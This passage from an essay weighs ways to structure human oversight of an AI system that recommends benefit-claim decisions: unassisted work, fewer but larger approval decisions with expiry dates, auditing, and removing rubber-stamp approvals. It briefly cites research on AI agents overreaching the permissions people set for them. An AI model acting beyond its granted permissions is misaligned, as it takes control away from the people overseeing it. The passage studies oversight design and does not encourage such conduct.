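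There is still a good case for some unassisted work. It gives the agency a regular measure of how well staff do alone, and it teaches new caseworkers a job they might otherwise never learn. It also forces the agency to keep enough people to do the work without the system. But it won't make caseworkers read recommendations more carefully when the system is on.

### Fewer but larger choices

The agency could instead stop asking for 120,000 clicks a year and ask the director to decide once a year about each of, say, 12 kinds of claim. She would see how often the system and the staff got that kind wrong, and which claims led to the worst errors. Most prompts provide much less information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that people approving an AI agent's plan usually see more than people approving a single command, who often see only one line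 of code.

A larger choice does more harm when it is wrong, and circumstances may change after someone makes it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that permissions people set for AI agents in advance may not fit later situations. The director's decisions therefore need expiry dates and clear limits.

They are also harder to audit, because 12 decisions a year are too few to estimate how many errors she catches. An auditor can at least check whether she has ever refused or restricted anything, and whether her reasons refer to the test results. If she has approved every proposal for five years, the proposals may all have been good, but somebody should recheck a few of them.

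### Removing the human step

If caseworkers spend two minutes approving each recommendation, the approvals take 333 hours a month. If they override 3% at random, as in the table's middle row, the office makes 770 errors instead of the 500 the system would make alone, so the agency would do better without the approvals.

The agency could use the same 333 hours to have staff decide 444 claims properly, at 45 minutes each. In the earlier example, the system got 31% of the hardest claims wrong and staff got 8% wrong. If staff decided 444 of those claims, there would be about 102 fewer errors, leaving about 400. Caseworkers would also be doing work that needs their skill.

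Before removing the approval step, the agency should find out why it fails. Caseworkers who have 20 seconds for each file may catch nothing because nobody could in that time, in which case the test result reflects the staffing. Giving them more time on a random set of claims would show whether they catch more. Steps that force people to stop and think might also help, although these can become routine too. If staff still add nothing, or the agency won't pay for the extra time, it should drop the approval step.

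The agency would then have to tell claimants that software makes these decisions. In the EU, this may change little in law, since the rules on solely automated decisions already cover those with only a token human check. But the director who authorised the system would have to answer to claimants for a refusal, which would no longer carry the name of a caseworker who never read the file.
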